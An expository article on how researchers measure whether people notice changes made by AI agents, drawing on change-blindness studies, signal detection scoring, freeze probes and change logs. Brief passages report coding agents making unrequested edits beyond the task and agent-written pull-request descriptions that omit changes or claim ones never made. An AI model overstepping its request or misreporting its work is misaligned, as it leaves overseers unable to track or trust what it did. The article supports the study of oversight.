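# Measuring whether people notice what AI agents changed

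## What it means to notice a change, and how noticing is scored

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can alter files, documents or other systems along the way. When several people share the work that an agent alters, some may carry on without knowing what changed. Experimenters can test directly whether people notice. Most of the methods are older than AI agents and come from the psychology of vision, research on pilots and other operators, and software engineering.

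Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent fixes it, but also changes a default in a separate settings file, so the program now deletes old customer records after 30 days instead of 90. All the tests pass. The next morning, a colleague opens the project to work on something else. The developer is the *delegator*, the person who gave the agent its task. The colleague is a *teammate*, someone who shares the work whether or not they asked for any of it. Both may be unaware that the default changed, and the teammate has no request in mind to compare the change with.

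Unrequested edits are common. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs of a coding agent running on 18 different models. They split each finished patch into blocks of changed lines, undid the blocks one at a time and reran the tests that define the task, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks they examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved. Human developers' own patches for those tasks had a similar share of unneeded code blocks, about 14%, but the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers under a second standard of need that also considered the program's behavior outside the tests. Goel and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit,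 since a block that no test requires may still serve what the developer wanted.

Testing what people notice is worthwhile even if agents are no sloppier than programmers, because someone who delegates to an agent may never have seen a line it added. A programmer who adds an extra line has at least typed it and can tell colleagues about it. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with an agent, the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for a code change. Sahni (2026), in *Rasoi*, adds that such edits may look correct while altering modules outside the scope of the request, so that developers lose track of how their codebase is evolving.

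### Change blindness and inattentional blindness

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change that is easy to see once someone points it out. The best-known laboratory demonstration is the flicker experiment in *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997), which alternated a photograph of a real scene with an altered copy. Each image stayed on the screen for 240 milliseconds, followed by a gray blank for 80 milliseconds, and each version appeared twice before the display switched to the other. In each of the 48 scenes, one object appeared and disappeared, changed color or moved. Ten people took part in each experiment, and they knew what kinds of change to expect. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, which guarded against guessing.

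Rensink and colleagues also tested whether observers found changes to important objects faster. They had five other people describe the scenes beforehand and counted an object as central if at least three mentioned it, and as marginal if none did. Observers needed an average of 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find a change to a marginal object, and more than 80 for some pictures. They found changes to central objects in an average of 7.3 alternations, or 4.7 seconds, even though these changes covered a somewhat smaller area. When the experimenters removed the blanks, observers found the changes in 1.4 alternations, under a second, and the difference between central and marginal objects disappeared.

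Rensink and colleagues attribute this to attention. A sudden change normally produces a flash of motion that draws the eye to it. A blank makes the whole picture flash, so observers have to search it item by item, starting with whatever interests them most. Two further experiments counted against simpler explanations. Showing each version for 560 milliseconds without interruption barely helped, so observers were not just short of time to take in the picture. Showing observers the name of the changed object beforehand helped a great deal, so the object was not hard to see. Showing them the name of a different object did not help.

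The teammate in the example sees the two versions a night apart rather than 80 milliseconds apart, and sees no flash because the file changed before anyone opened it. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005) distinguishes between seeing a change happen and inferring from memory that something is different. It cites an experiment in which a building faded out of a photograph over 12 seconds. Many observers noticed nothing, but realized the building had gone when they saw the original picture again. The teammate can only infer the change in this way, which requires remembering the old value or having a record of it.

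A *diff* displays the exact differences between two versions of a file, so it supplies that record and shows where the change is. A *summary*, the short account of the work that the agent usually writes itself, may act more like the cue word in the flicker experiment. It can direct the teammate to the settings file or only to the date function. This is only an analogy, because the flicker experiment didn't involve reading code. Experiments on diffs and summaries are needed to measure how well they work.

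People can also miss a change in something they are looking straight at. Simons and Levin tested this on the campus of Cornell University in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998). An experimenter with a map stopped a pedestrian and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view, a second experimenter took the first one's place and then continued the conversation. The two experimenters wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about 5 centimeters. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported the switch.

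All seven who noticed the switch were students of about the experimenters' age. Simons and Levin suspected that the older pedestrians had categorized the stranger as a student and remembered few other details, so they repeated the experiment with the same two experimenters dressed as construction workers and 12 students as the pedestrians. This time only 4 of the 12 reported the switch when the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. With samples of 15 and 12, the experiments show that people can miss such a change, but they don't reliably estimate how often. They also support one of the field's core findings listed by Simons and Ambinder (2005), that attention may be necessary but not sufficient for detecting a change. A person must also remember the particular feature that changed. For example, a teammate who read the settings file last week may remember that it sets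 a retention period but not that the period was 90 days.

Change blindness is easy to confuse with a related failure, *inattentional blindness*. Jensen, Yao and colleagues (2011), in *Change blindness and inattentional blindness*, define change blindness as the failure to notice an obvious change, and inattentional blindness as the failure to notice an unexpected item. Only change blindness involves comparing two states. A teammate who does not realize that 90 has become 30 shows change blindness. If the agent had instead added a block of code in the middle of the screen, and the teammate, busy with another function, never noticed it, that would be inattentional blindness.

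*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) is the standard demonstration of inattentional blindness. Observers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit, or in other versions a woman with an open umbrella, walked through the players for 5 seconds. Of 192 observers, 46% did not report her. Among observers who kept a single count, 64% noticed her, compared with 45% of those who counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. In the gorilla version, 58% of those following the team in black noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those following the team in white. If the same holds for code review, a reviewer looking for one kind of problem in a patch would tend to notice surprises that resemble it and miss others.

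### From display to action

In ordinary speech, "noticing" covers several separate events. The change has to be displayed to a person, who then has to look at it, register it as a change, understand what it does, judge whether it is acceptable or wrong, and act on that judgment. The teammate in the example can fail at any of these steps.

| Link | How the teammate can fail |
|---|---|
| Displayed | The agent's summary covers only the date function, and the teammate never opens the settings file or the diff. |
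| Looked at | The line is in the diff, but the teammate scrolls past it. |
| Registered as a change | The teammate reads "30" and takes it for the value that was always there. |
| Understood | The teammate sees that 90 became 30 but thinks the number controls how long a user stays logged in. |
| Judged | The teammate knows that records will now disappear sooner and wrongly assumes that the delegator asked for this. |
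| Acted on | The teammate thinks the change is wrong, means to raise it, and forgets. |

Agents sometimes leave changes out of their descriptions of their work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) written by agents. They found a clear mismatch in 1.7%, but this figure is rough because their automatic score detected only about 55% of the mismatches in a sample they had labeled by hand. They also classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. Of these, 22% left out significant changes and 45% claimed changes the agent had not made. A teammate who reads only a description that omits a change has no chance to notice it, so missing it should not be scored as a lapse of attention.

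People can also look at something without registering it. In the gorilla video, observers had to follow the ball and the players to count passes, and the unexpected figure crossed the path of both more than once. Evidence that a person opened a diff, or even that their gaze rested on the changed line, therefore shows only that they looked.

People's actions are hard to interpret because the same action can follow from several states of mind. Participants in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* preferred checking the generated code to reading the agent's explanations of it, yet they rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the other 90% deserved to stay, whether participants missed some bad changes, or whether they saw them and decided to fix them later.

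Catching an error is also different from noticing a change, and a person can do either without the other. A teammate who knows that the company has promised to keep records for 90 days will see "30" in the settings file and call it wrong, perhaps without knowing that the value was different yesterday. Another may see that 90 became 30, understand exactly what follows, and approve it. A researcher who counts the bugs that participants report is therefore measuring judgment, and the count leaves out harmless changes that participants noticed and harmful ones that they noticed but thought harmless.

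### Four direct tests

In a *change detection* test, people see two versions of something, with or without an interval between them, and report whether anything differs and what. The test measures whether a person registers a change. The results depend heavily on what people are told. The observers in the flicker experiment knew that every picture contained a change, while the pedestrians at Cornell did not know that they were in an experiment. Results from people who are deliberately searching show what they can find, but probably overstate what they would find while doing other work.

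A *recall probe* is a question about what changed or how the result works, asked after the work is over and participants no longer have access to it. It tests registering and understanding only through memory, so a wrong answer may mean that the person never took in the change or has since forgotten it. Simons and Chabris review earlier experiments that give some idea of how much forgetting contributes. In a video much like theirs, 35% of viewers reported a woman with an umbrella when they saw the whole recording, and 33% did when it stopped just after she had left the picture. When it stopped with her halfway across, only 7% reported her. Asking sooner did not help, which suggests that most viewers who didn't report her had never consciously seen her. Facts about a codebase that a person learned an hour ago may well fade differently.

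Researchers who use a *freeze probe* stop a task without warning, hide the display and ask factual questions about the state of things at that moment. They use it to measure *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The probe can therefore test what people have registered and understood while they are still working. However, a teammate may answer correctly that the program keeps records for 30 days without knowing that it used to keep them longer, so researchers have to ask about the change itself to find out whether people noticed it.

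A *planted change* is an alteration that experimenters insert and record, so they know what there is to notice. Software engineers use the same method to evaluate test suites. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code, and the tests that agents had added detected 68% of them. With human readers, the result is a *catch rate*, the share of planted changes that people detect. This rate depends on what counts as detecting. If readers only have to mark whatever is different, the catch rate measures registering. If they have to report what is wrong, it also measures judgment, and if they have to repair it, it measures action as well. A reader may register 15 changes, object to 8 and repair 5, which gives three different catch rates for the same session. The other tests can also use planted changes, since a researcher can plant one and then ask about it with a recall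 probe.

Ratings of one's own awareness should not count as a measure of noticing, although they are easy to collect and many studies use them. To rate how much they noticed, people would have to know what they missed. When Simons and Levin described their door experiment to 50 psychology students, all 50 expected that they would notice the switch between experimenters. Direct questions after the fact can also mislead. Of the 12 students who met the construction workers, three initially said they had seen nothing unusual, then claimed to have noticed the switch when the experimenter asked about it directly. None of the three could accurately describe a difference between the two experimenters.

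Self-reports can also understate what people noticed. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people in all. In one, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people then had to choose which side the line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, even the people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. Ratings measure how well informed people feel, which may influence whether they check, but they cannot replace a count of what people noticed.

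### Scoring hits and false alarms together

A catch rate is not enough on its own, because a reader who marks every passage as changed catches every change. Researchers therefore include unaltered passages and count *false alarms*, which are reports of a change where there was none. With signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, they can use both counts to measure separately how well a person tells changed passages from unchanged ones and how readily that person says "changed."

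The theory works as follows. Each passage gives the reader some amount of evidence that it has changed. Altered passages give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some untouched passages look more suspicious than some altered ones. The reader flags a passage when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*. Flagging an altered passage is a hit and leaving it unflagged is a miss; flagging an untouched passage is a false alarm. If the evidence from each kind of passage follows a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, then the distance between their centers measures the reader's *sensitivity*, written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

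d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, a proportion of 0.84 gives about 1, and proportions below 0.50 give negative values. A reader who flags altered and untouched passages equally often has a d′ of zero. *Response bias*, the reader's general leaning toward one answer, has a formula of its own:

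c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reader leans toward "unchanged," and a negative c means a leaning toward "changed."

Now take two readers who each go through 40 passages, of which 20 contain a planted change and 20 are untouched.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted changes caught | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Untouched passages flagged | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
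| z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.842 | 0 |
| Sensitivity d′ | about 1.10 | about 0.84 |
| Bias c | 0.29 | −0.42 |

Reader B catches more of the planted changes than reader A but is worse at telling changed passages from unchanged ones. B flags 26 passages and is right about 16 of them, while A flags 16 and is right about 12. The model predicts that if A kept a d′ of 1.10 but flagged passages as readily as B, with a false-alarm rate of one half, A would catch about 86% of the planted changes, or 17 of the 20, one more than B.

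B missed four changes and A missed eight, so a team may prefer B despite the extra false alarms if a missed change could delete customer records. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how much time a needless check takes, and sensitivity measures neither. Comparing d′ does keep us from concluding that B's tools or training made changes easier to see, when B may simply have flagged more. The same caution applies if A and B are two groups of readers, one with a summary and one with a diff.

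With only forty passages, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.43 by the usual large-sample approximation, so a gap of 0.25 between two readers could easily be chance. Extreme scores are also a problem. For example, a reader with no false alarms has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. Nartker and colleagues dealt with this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) before calculating the rates.

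In the fifth experiment by Nartker and colleagues, 71% of the people who had an unexpected shape on their screens said afterwards that they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those who had no such shape. These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.45, which is a marked bias toward answering "I noticed nothing." The d′ hardly depends on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. When the researchers recalculated it with one curve 25% wider or narrower than the other, it stayed between 1.9 and 2.1. In earlier studies of inattentional blindness, researchers generally asked only the people who had something to notice, so they could not tell failing to see from reluctance to say so.

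Nartker and colleagues could use only one critical trial per person, because after the first question everyone is on the lookout and the event is no longer unexpected. They therefore calculated d′ and c for the whole group as though it were a single observer, which reveals little about any individual. Readers A and B each judged 40 passages, enough for individual scores. But unlike the teammate who opened the project in the morning, they knew they were looking for changes. Half of their passages also contained a change, whereas real errors are rare, and that rarity affects detection.

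## Pausing a task to ask what people know about an AI teammate

Readers A and B spent their whole session looking for changes, which few people do at work. A freeze probe suits people who are busy with something else, because they can work as usual until it interrupts them.

The best-known version is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s for testing aircraft cockpits. It has separate questions for her three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes how pilots lose this awareness. A pilot's picture of the flight drifts from reality, and the pilot interprets later events to fit that picture until one clearly contradicts it. The teammate who still believes that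 records last 90 days could make the same mistake and blame the first complaints about missing records on a fault in the search page.

### How the technique works

The experimenters first analyze the task by asking experienced people about the goals of the job, the decisions each goal involves and the facts each decision requires. They then turn those facts into questions. The list is usually too long to answer at one stop, so each stop uses a sample. Participants practice the task and the question format before any answer counts.

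In the original design, the task pauses at random times so that people cannot prepare. Many experimenters use fixed times instead. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), an experiment with a surveillance game, the pauses came every minute and each participant answered 48 questions in all. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working alongside a robot, used three set points, one of them timed for an encounter with a remote-control car. Set points ensure that there is something to ask about, but when pauses come at regular intervals, people can refresh their memory just before the next one.

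During a stop, the screen goes blank and participants answer from memory about the state of things just before it. The software has recorded that state, and the experimenters score each answer against the record, keeping the three levels separate. Some questions have several correct items. For these, *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets, used the following formula:

score = (items in both the record and the answer) ÷ (items in either one)

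Suppose an agent has changed four files. One teammate names two of them and nothing else, and scores 2/4, or 0.5. Another names all four, plus four the agent never touched, and scores 4/8, also 0.5. The formula penalizes both omissions and false alarms but merges them into one number, so experimenters who want to separate sensitivity from bias have to keep a count of each.

The three levels might apply as follows to a team that shares a project with an agent. The agent is still working when a human teammate opens the project in the morning, and an hour later the task is paused for questions.

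| Level | Sample question | How to establish the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these eight files has the agent changed since yesterday evening? | Check the project's version history. |
| Comprehension | A customer record is 45 days old. Will the program keep it or delete it tonight, and why? | Run the program on a test record. It deletes the record, because the limit is now 30 days. |
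| Projection | If nobody intervenes, which file will the agent edit next? | Let the agent continue after the stop and record what it does. |

The experimenter asks for a reason in the comprehension question because a guess between "keep" and "delete" has an even chance of being right. To test whether the teammate noticed the change itself, the experimenter can add "What was the limit yesterday?", preferably at the end so it can't give away the other answers.

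### Explanations from a teammate in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) used SAGAT to test whether explanations help people follow a machine teammate. A person and a software robot had to build a four-level house from 89 parts in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The robot could gather wood and stone and craft tools, but only the person could build.

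This robot belongs to an earlier generation of AI. The researchers wrote its rules by hand as small decision trees with four outcomes each. The robot used one tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose its own next action, with a different version of the second tree for each of the game's five phases. Because the explanations came straight from these rules, they were always accurate. Language-model agents describe their own work with no such guarantee, and Gong and colleagues found that some leave out significant changes.

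In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions, in random order. All three showed the game from both the person's and the robot's point of view, and one showed nothing more. Another added short phrases for the robot's current action and its guess about the person, such as "Mine Andesite Stone." The third added the full decision trees with the active branches highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes, five times per condition. Each time, people answered three multiple-choice questions per level, for a total of 135 questions each.

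For perception, viewers answered questions such as what the robot was doing or how many pieces of wood were in the shared chest. For comprehension, they answered true-or-false questions, such as whether the robot's current strategy allowed it to chop birch wood or whether it took the person's actions into account. The projection questions included what the robot would do next if the person repeated the same action. Someone guessing would get half the true-or-false questions right but about a quarter of those with four options, so raw scores can be compared between conditions but not between levels.

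Explanations did not significantly change perception scores. Paleja and colleagues conclude that seeing both points of view was enough for perception, but scores would also be similar if viewers missed the same things in all three conditions. Viewers scored higher on comprehension with either kind of explanation than with none, and higher with the decision trees than with the phrases. Only the decision trees significantly improved projection scores compared with no explanation.

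Viewers with the trees did better on comprehension partly because the trees displayed the facts being tested, while viewers without them had to infer the robot's rules from its behavior. Still, the result shows that people took the information in and could use it with the screen blank, which is worth testing for any summary or diff. The gain in projection is more impressive because some of those questions required viewers to work out a consequence. The robot's strategy changed from one phase to the next, but viewers were never asked whether it had changed, so the study measured how well they knew their teammate's current rules and not whether they noticed the change.

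For the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves. They built the house with the robot three times, once under each condition, believing they were meeting three different robots. Paleja and colleagues measured how long each house took. They split the group into 17 experts and 13 novices based on each person's time on an earlier solo build.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with the decision trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when they saw the robot's guesses about them as well as its own rules. So the display that produced the best answers in the first study did not speed up either group in the second.

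Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading the explanations took attention away from building, and that experts already expected a helpful robot to behave much as it did. That is plausible, but a workload questionnaire found no significant differences between the conditions. The researchers also left freeze probes out of the second study to avoid disrupting the game, and assumed that each explanation would give players the awareness it had given viewers. Players busy building a house may have barely glanced at the decision trees, in which case their times are weak evidence of the value of being well informed. Even so, participants rated the robot with decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. A team that chose its tools by such ratings could have picked a display that slowed its experts down.

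Other research also suggests that awareness and performance are only loosely connected. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews displays that make an automated system more transparent. These displays tend to improve both awareness and performance, but some add mental effort or help with one task and not another.

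Researchers do not appear to have run a freeze-probe experiment with a language-model agent in 2025 or 2026, at least judging by computer science preprints, where work on such agents usually appears first. Recent studies mostly use freeze probes with robots and vehicles. For example, *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) had 66 people work with unmanned ground vehicles in a simulator. The simulator paused five times per trial, and at each pause participants answered one question per level about each vehicle.

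Studies with language models have used other measures. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) compared two forms of guidance from a language model with no such guidance, and recorded participants' eye movements and behavior. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), people who searched for information together generally rated their own "mutual awareness" better with a language model's help than with ordinary search. Neither measure shows what participants could have told an experimenter about the agent's work if the screen had gone blank.

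### The dispute over validity

Paleja and colleagues call SAGAT highly intrusive. Pausing a task breaks people's concentration, and interruptions can increase stress and errors. Researchers can check for these effects by having some participants do the task without pauses and comparing the results. Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* and concluded that SAGAT does not intrude on performance. However, she was judging her own technique, and results from simulators may not carry over to office work. A pause could disrupt a programmer halfway through tracing a bug more than it disrupts a pilot in a simulator.

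Critics also argue that SAGAT may test memory instead of awareness because the display is hidden. As Nguyen and colleagues note, someone who fails to recall an inconspicuous detail does not necessarily have a poor grasp of the situation. Endsley's review found that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory. The questions come within moments of the events, and asking sooner made no difference in the umbrella videos that Simons and Chabris reviewed. But the objection is stronger for software, where people have good reason not to memorize things, and a competent programmer may not remember the retention period but know which file to open.

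Questions can also teach people what to watch. After the first stop, Paleja and colleagues' viewers knew they might be asked how much wood was in the chest, with 14 stops left. Randomizing the order of the conditions spreads this effect evenly across them but does not remove it, so the scores may overstate what people would notice if they didn't expect questions. Experimenters can draw on a large pool of questions, analyze the first stop separately, or stop each person only once. The last option is the safest for studying unexpected changes, but it requires many participants because each person provides only one critical trial, as Nartker and colleagues found.

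The *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), which researchers first used with air traffic controllers, avoids the memory problem by leaving the display on. The task continues while the person answers, and the experimenter records the answer and the time taken. Usually, the person gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. Someone with good awareness should either know the answer or know where to look, and so should respond quickly.

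This method has a serious drawback for studying unnoticed changes, because the question itself prompts people to look. When asked how long the program keeps customer records, the human teammate opens the settings file, reads "30" and answers correctly within seconds, though nothing had prompted them to check all morning. SPAM can therefore show how easily people find a fact once they have a reason to look for it, but not whether they had a reason before the question.

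Endsley's review compared the two methods directly and found SAGAT sensitive in 94% of cases and SPAM in 64%. Real-time probes, a related kind of question that people answer without a freeze, were sensitive in 73%. "Sensitivity" here means that the measure responds to differences between the conditions an experiment compares, such as two displays, and should not be confused with d′. SPAM also interfered with the task in 40% of the studies examined. Its response times are hard to interpret because someone who answers slowly may be poorly informed, busy or careful.

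These figures favor SAGAT, but the 94% doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows in how many of those experiments people's awareness really differed. Journals also tend to prefer studies that find a difference. The review also found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. If SAGAT's extra sensitivity reflected differences that mattered to the task, one might expect it to predict performance better.

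The cheapest alternative is to ask people to rate their own awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the most popular scale, the *Situation Awareness Rating Technique* (SART). After the task, people give ten ratings. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), namely how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four concern the attention they had available (S), and three how well they understood the situation (U). The score is:

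SART = U − (D − S)

An unnoticed change can raise this score. Suppose two teammates rate each item from 1 to 7, and each one's ratings add up to 15 for understanding and 18 for available attention. One has seen several of the agent's edits and finds the project unstable, so her demand ratings add up to 14 and her score is 15 − (14 − 18) = 19. The other missed the edits and thinks little happened overnight, so his demand ratings add up to 4 and his score is 15 − (4 − 18) = 29, well above hers.

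Nguyen and colleagues add that people who perform well tend to rate their awareness as good, and that they forget the periods when it was poor. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers' confidence stayed flat across tasks while their detection of an agent's defects varied. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* similarly found that, in groups handling a simulated emergency, members' impressions of how well the team thought together did not predict its performance.

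### Who needs to know what

The questions so far have concerned one person's knowledge. A team also has to coordinate, so it matters how much its members know in common. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe two main accounts of what they need to share. In Endsley's account, each member needs the information their role requires, and members share awareness only where those needs overlap. In the theory of *distributed situation awareness*, knowledge belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Members' views must be compatible but need not be identical, and it matters most that the right information reaches the right member in time. Gao and colleagues build on this second theory and argue that an AI teammate must maintain its own awareness and exchange it with the people on the team.

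Neither account requires everyone to know every edit, so a probe should have different questions for different people. The delegator needs to know whether the agent went beyond the request, while the teammate needs to know which edits affect the work planned for that morning. If the delegator knows about the new retention period and the teammate does not, averaging their scores would hide the gap that causes problems. The two may also agree and be wrong, for example if both are sure that the period is still 90 days, which is why SAGAT scores answers against a record.

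When a teammate is an AI agent, experimenters can also ask people what the agent knows. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists an AI system's knowledge, along with its present and future performance, among the things people must be aware of to oversee it. In the running example, an experimenter could ask whether the agent had access to the company's promise to keep records for 90 days. A teammate who knows the agent didn't have access has a reason to check the settings file even before seeing any change.

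*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether shared awareness can last in a team of people and AI agents. Theories of team awareness assume that members who compare notes will gradually converge, because the tasks and their teammates' behavior stay within known bounds. But language-model agents can revise their plans in the middle of a task, and an update can change how they behave from one day to the next. Lou and colleagues argue that people may therefore agree with an agent at one moment and still lose control of what it does afterwards. They did not test this argument with an experiment, but it implies that one good score early in a task is poor evidence about the rest of the task. Repeated probes could test it by showing whether scores rise or fall as the agent works.

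### When the agent works for hours and nobody is watching

SAGAT needs a task that experimenters can halt and a display that they can hide. Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, acknowledge in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025) that this limits SAGAT's use in real settings. They recorded brain activity as a possible alternative that would not interrupt people. But a delegator who gives an agent a task at noon and spends the afternoon in meetings has nothing in front of them to be aware of. The state of the project is spread across files, messages and the agent's *trace*, the step-by-step record of its actions and stated reasons.

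Stopping people when they are about to rely on what they know, for example when they open the project, give the agent its next instruction or approve a merge, would make more sense than stopping them at random. Random stops during the agent's run would mostly catch people who have had no chance to learn anything. Surveys of developers give some idea of when people rely on what they know. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 51% named changes beyond the request as a reason for intervening. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. An experimenter could ask questions at a random selection of these points, because people quizzed at every milestone would soon start studying for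 the quiz.

The experimenter would have to block access to the files, the diff, the summary and the conversation with the agent, instead of blanking a screen. The agent should pause too, or the software should at least save a copy of the project at that moment. Otherwise the agent's edits might change the correct answer while the person is typing.

When a delegator has just returned from an absence, a low score also doesn't mean they were inattentive. Scores at that point serve as a baseline to compare with scores from people who have read the agent's summary or diff. The two groups should be different people, because anyone who had answered the questions before would know what to look for in the summary. If 20% of one group knew about the retention period before reading anything and 55% of the other knew after reading a summary, the summary would have added about 35 percentage points. Asking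 immediately after the reading keeps this separate from how much people remember once the work is over, which recall probes measure.

Projection questions need more care than they did in Minecraft, where fixed rules determined the robot's next action. A language-model agent restarted from the same saved copy may do something different each time. The experimenter could restart it ten times and accept as correct any file that it edits next in, say, at least three runs. The experimenter could also ask about consequences that don't depend on the agent's next step, such as which of the teammate's own tests will fail after the merge.

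Nobody can hold a large project in memory, so it would be reasonable to ask each question twice, first with everything hidden and then, as in SPAM, with the files open and the answer timed. Someone who can't answer from memory but finds the answer in ten seconds could have dealt with the change if something had prompted them to look. If they can't find it in the files either, they need a better record of what the agent did.

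The main drawback is the time required. A person who returns to the agent's work three times a day and answers nine questions each time would need five working days to answer the 135 questions that Paleja and colleagues' viewers answered in about an hour. An update to the agent's model during that week could also change the behavior that participants were learning to predict.

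## Catching up after an absence: change logs, replays and awareness ratings

People who return to shared work did not see the changes happen, so they rely on memory or a record to find them. In the early 2000s, Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John of Pacific Science & Engineering compared several kinds of record in a simulation of naval air defense that involved no AI agent. They planted changes, took people away from the display and counted how many changes they reported.

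### Lists and replays on a naval display

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes a 2003 experiment in which undergraduates watched a map of 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the changes that most threatened their own ship. They also had to leave the map for a minute at a time to do mental arithmetic. Students who had only the map, which showed the current situation, correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26% after they tried it.

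Other students also had an automatic log of changes. The simplest version was a fixed table beside the map that listed changes chronologically. It improved performance, but adding a red circle around each changed aircraft on the map did not improve it further. The best version was *CHEX* (Change History Explicit), a table that people could also sort by aircraft or type of change. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlighted its rows. With 40 aircraft on the map, CHEX improved identification speed by 80% over the map alone and by 40% over the version with circles.

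*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested whether an instant replay of the missed period, which lets people watch the changes happen, would work even better. The US Office of Naval Research funded the study. The researchers recruited 35 people through Craigslist, local universities and their own company, and randomly assigned them to five displays, an average of seven people per display.

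Each participant monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes per scenario. About half of these were inbound aircraft crossing a ring 75, 50 or 25 miles from the ship. The others included new arrivals, sudden drops in altitude and turns toward the ship. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank without warning for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving, and participants filled in a workload questionnaire. Between 13 and 18 of the changes happened during these interruptions.

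To report a change, participants had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its range. A change counted as missed if they had not reported it within three minutes or by the end of the scenario. The catch rate therefore measures whether people noticed and identified a change, but not whether they judged how dangerous it was.

| Display | Help with finding changes | Changes caught |
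|---|---|---|
| Map only | None beyond the current position and data of each aircraft | 60% |
| Replay | On request, everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with a sound and a red triangle at each change; the triangles vanish when the replay ends | Nearly 80% |
| Markers only | A sound and a triangle when the change happens; the triangle stays until the person reports the change | More than with either replay |
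| CHEX | A table row with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change | 100% |

People using only the map took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, not counting the interruption itself. The plain replay raised these times to 22 and 32 seconds, while CHEX cut them to 1 and 10. CHEX users also made the fewest errors. St. John and colleagues counted an error when someone reported an attribute that had not changed.

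The replay helped little even with changes that happened while people were away. Its users reported only half of them. That is about the same as with the map alone, for which *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports a miss rate of up to 48% for such changes.

Part of the trouble was that the replay showed a two-minute interruption, with its five or six changes, in only six seconds. People still had to spot each change by eye among dozens of moving aircraft. St. John and Smallman point out that people also couldn't monitor the live situation during a replay, which in effect lengthened the interruption. The triangles drew attention to the right aircraft but disappeared at the end of the replay, just when people were ready to report what they had seen.

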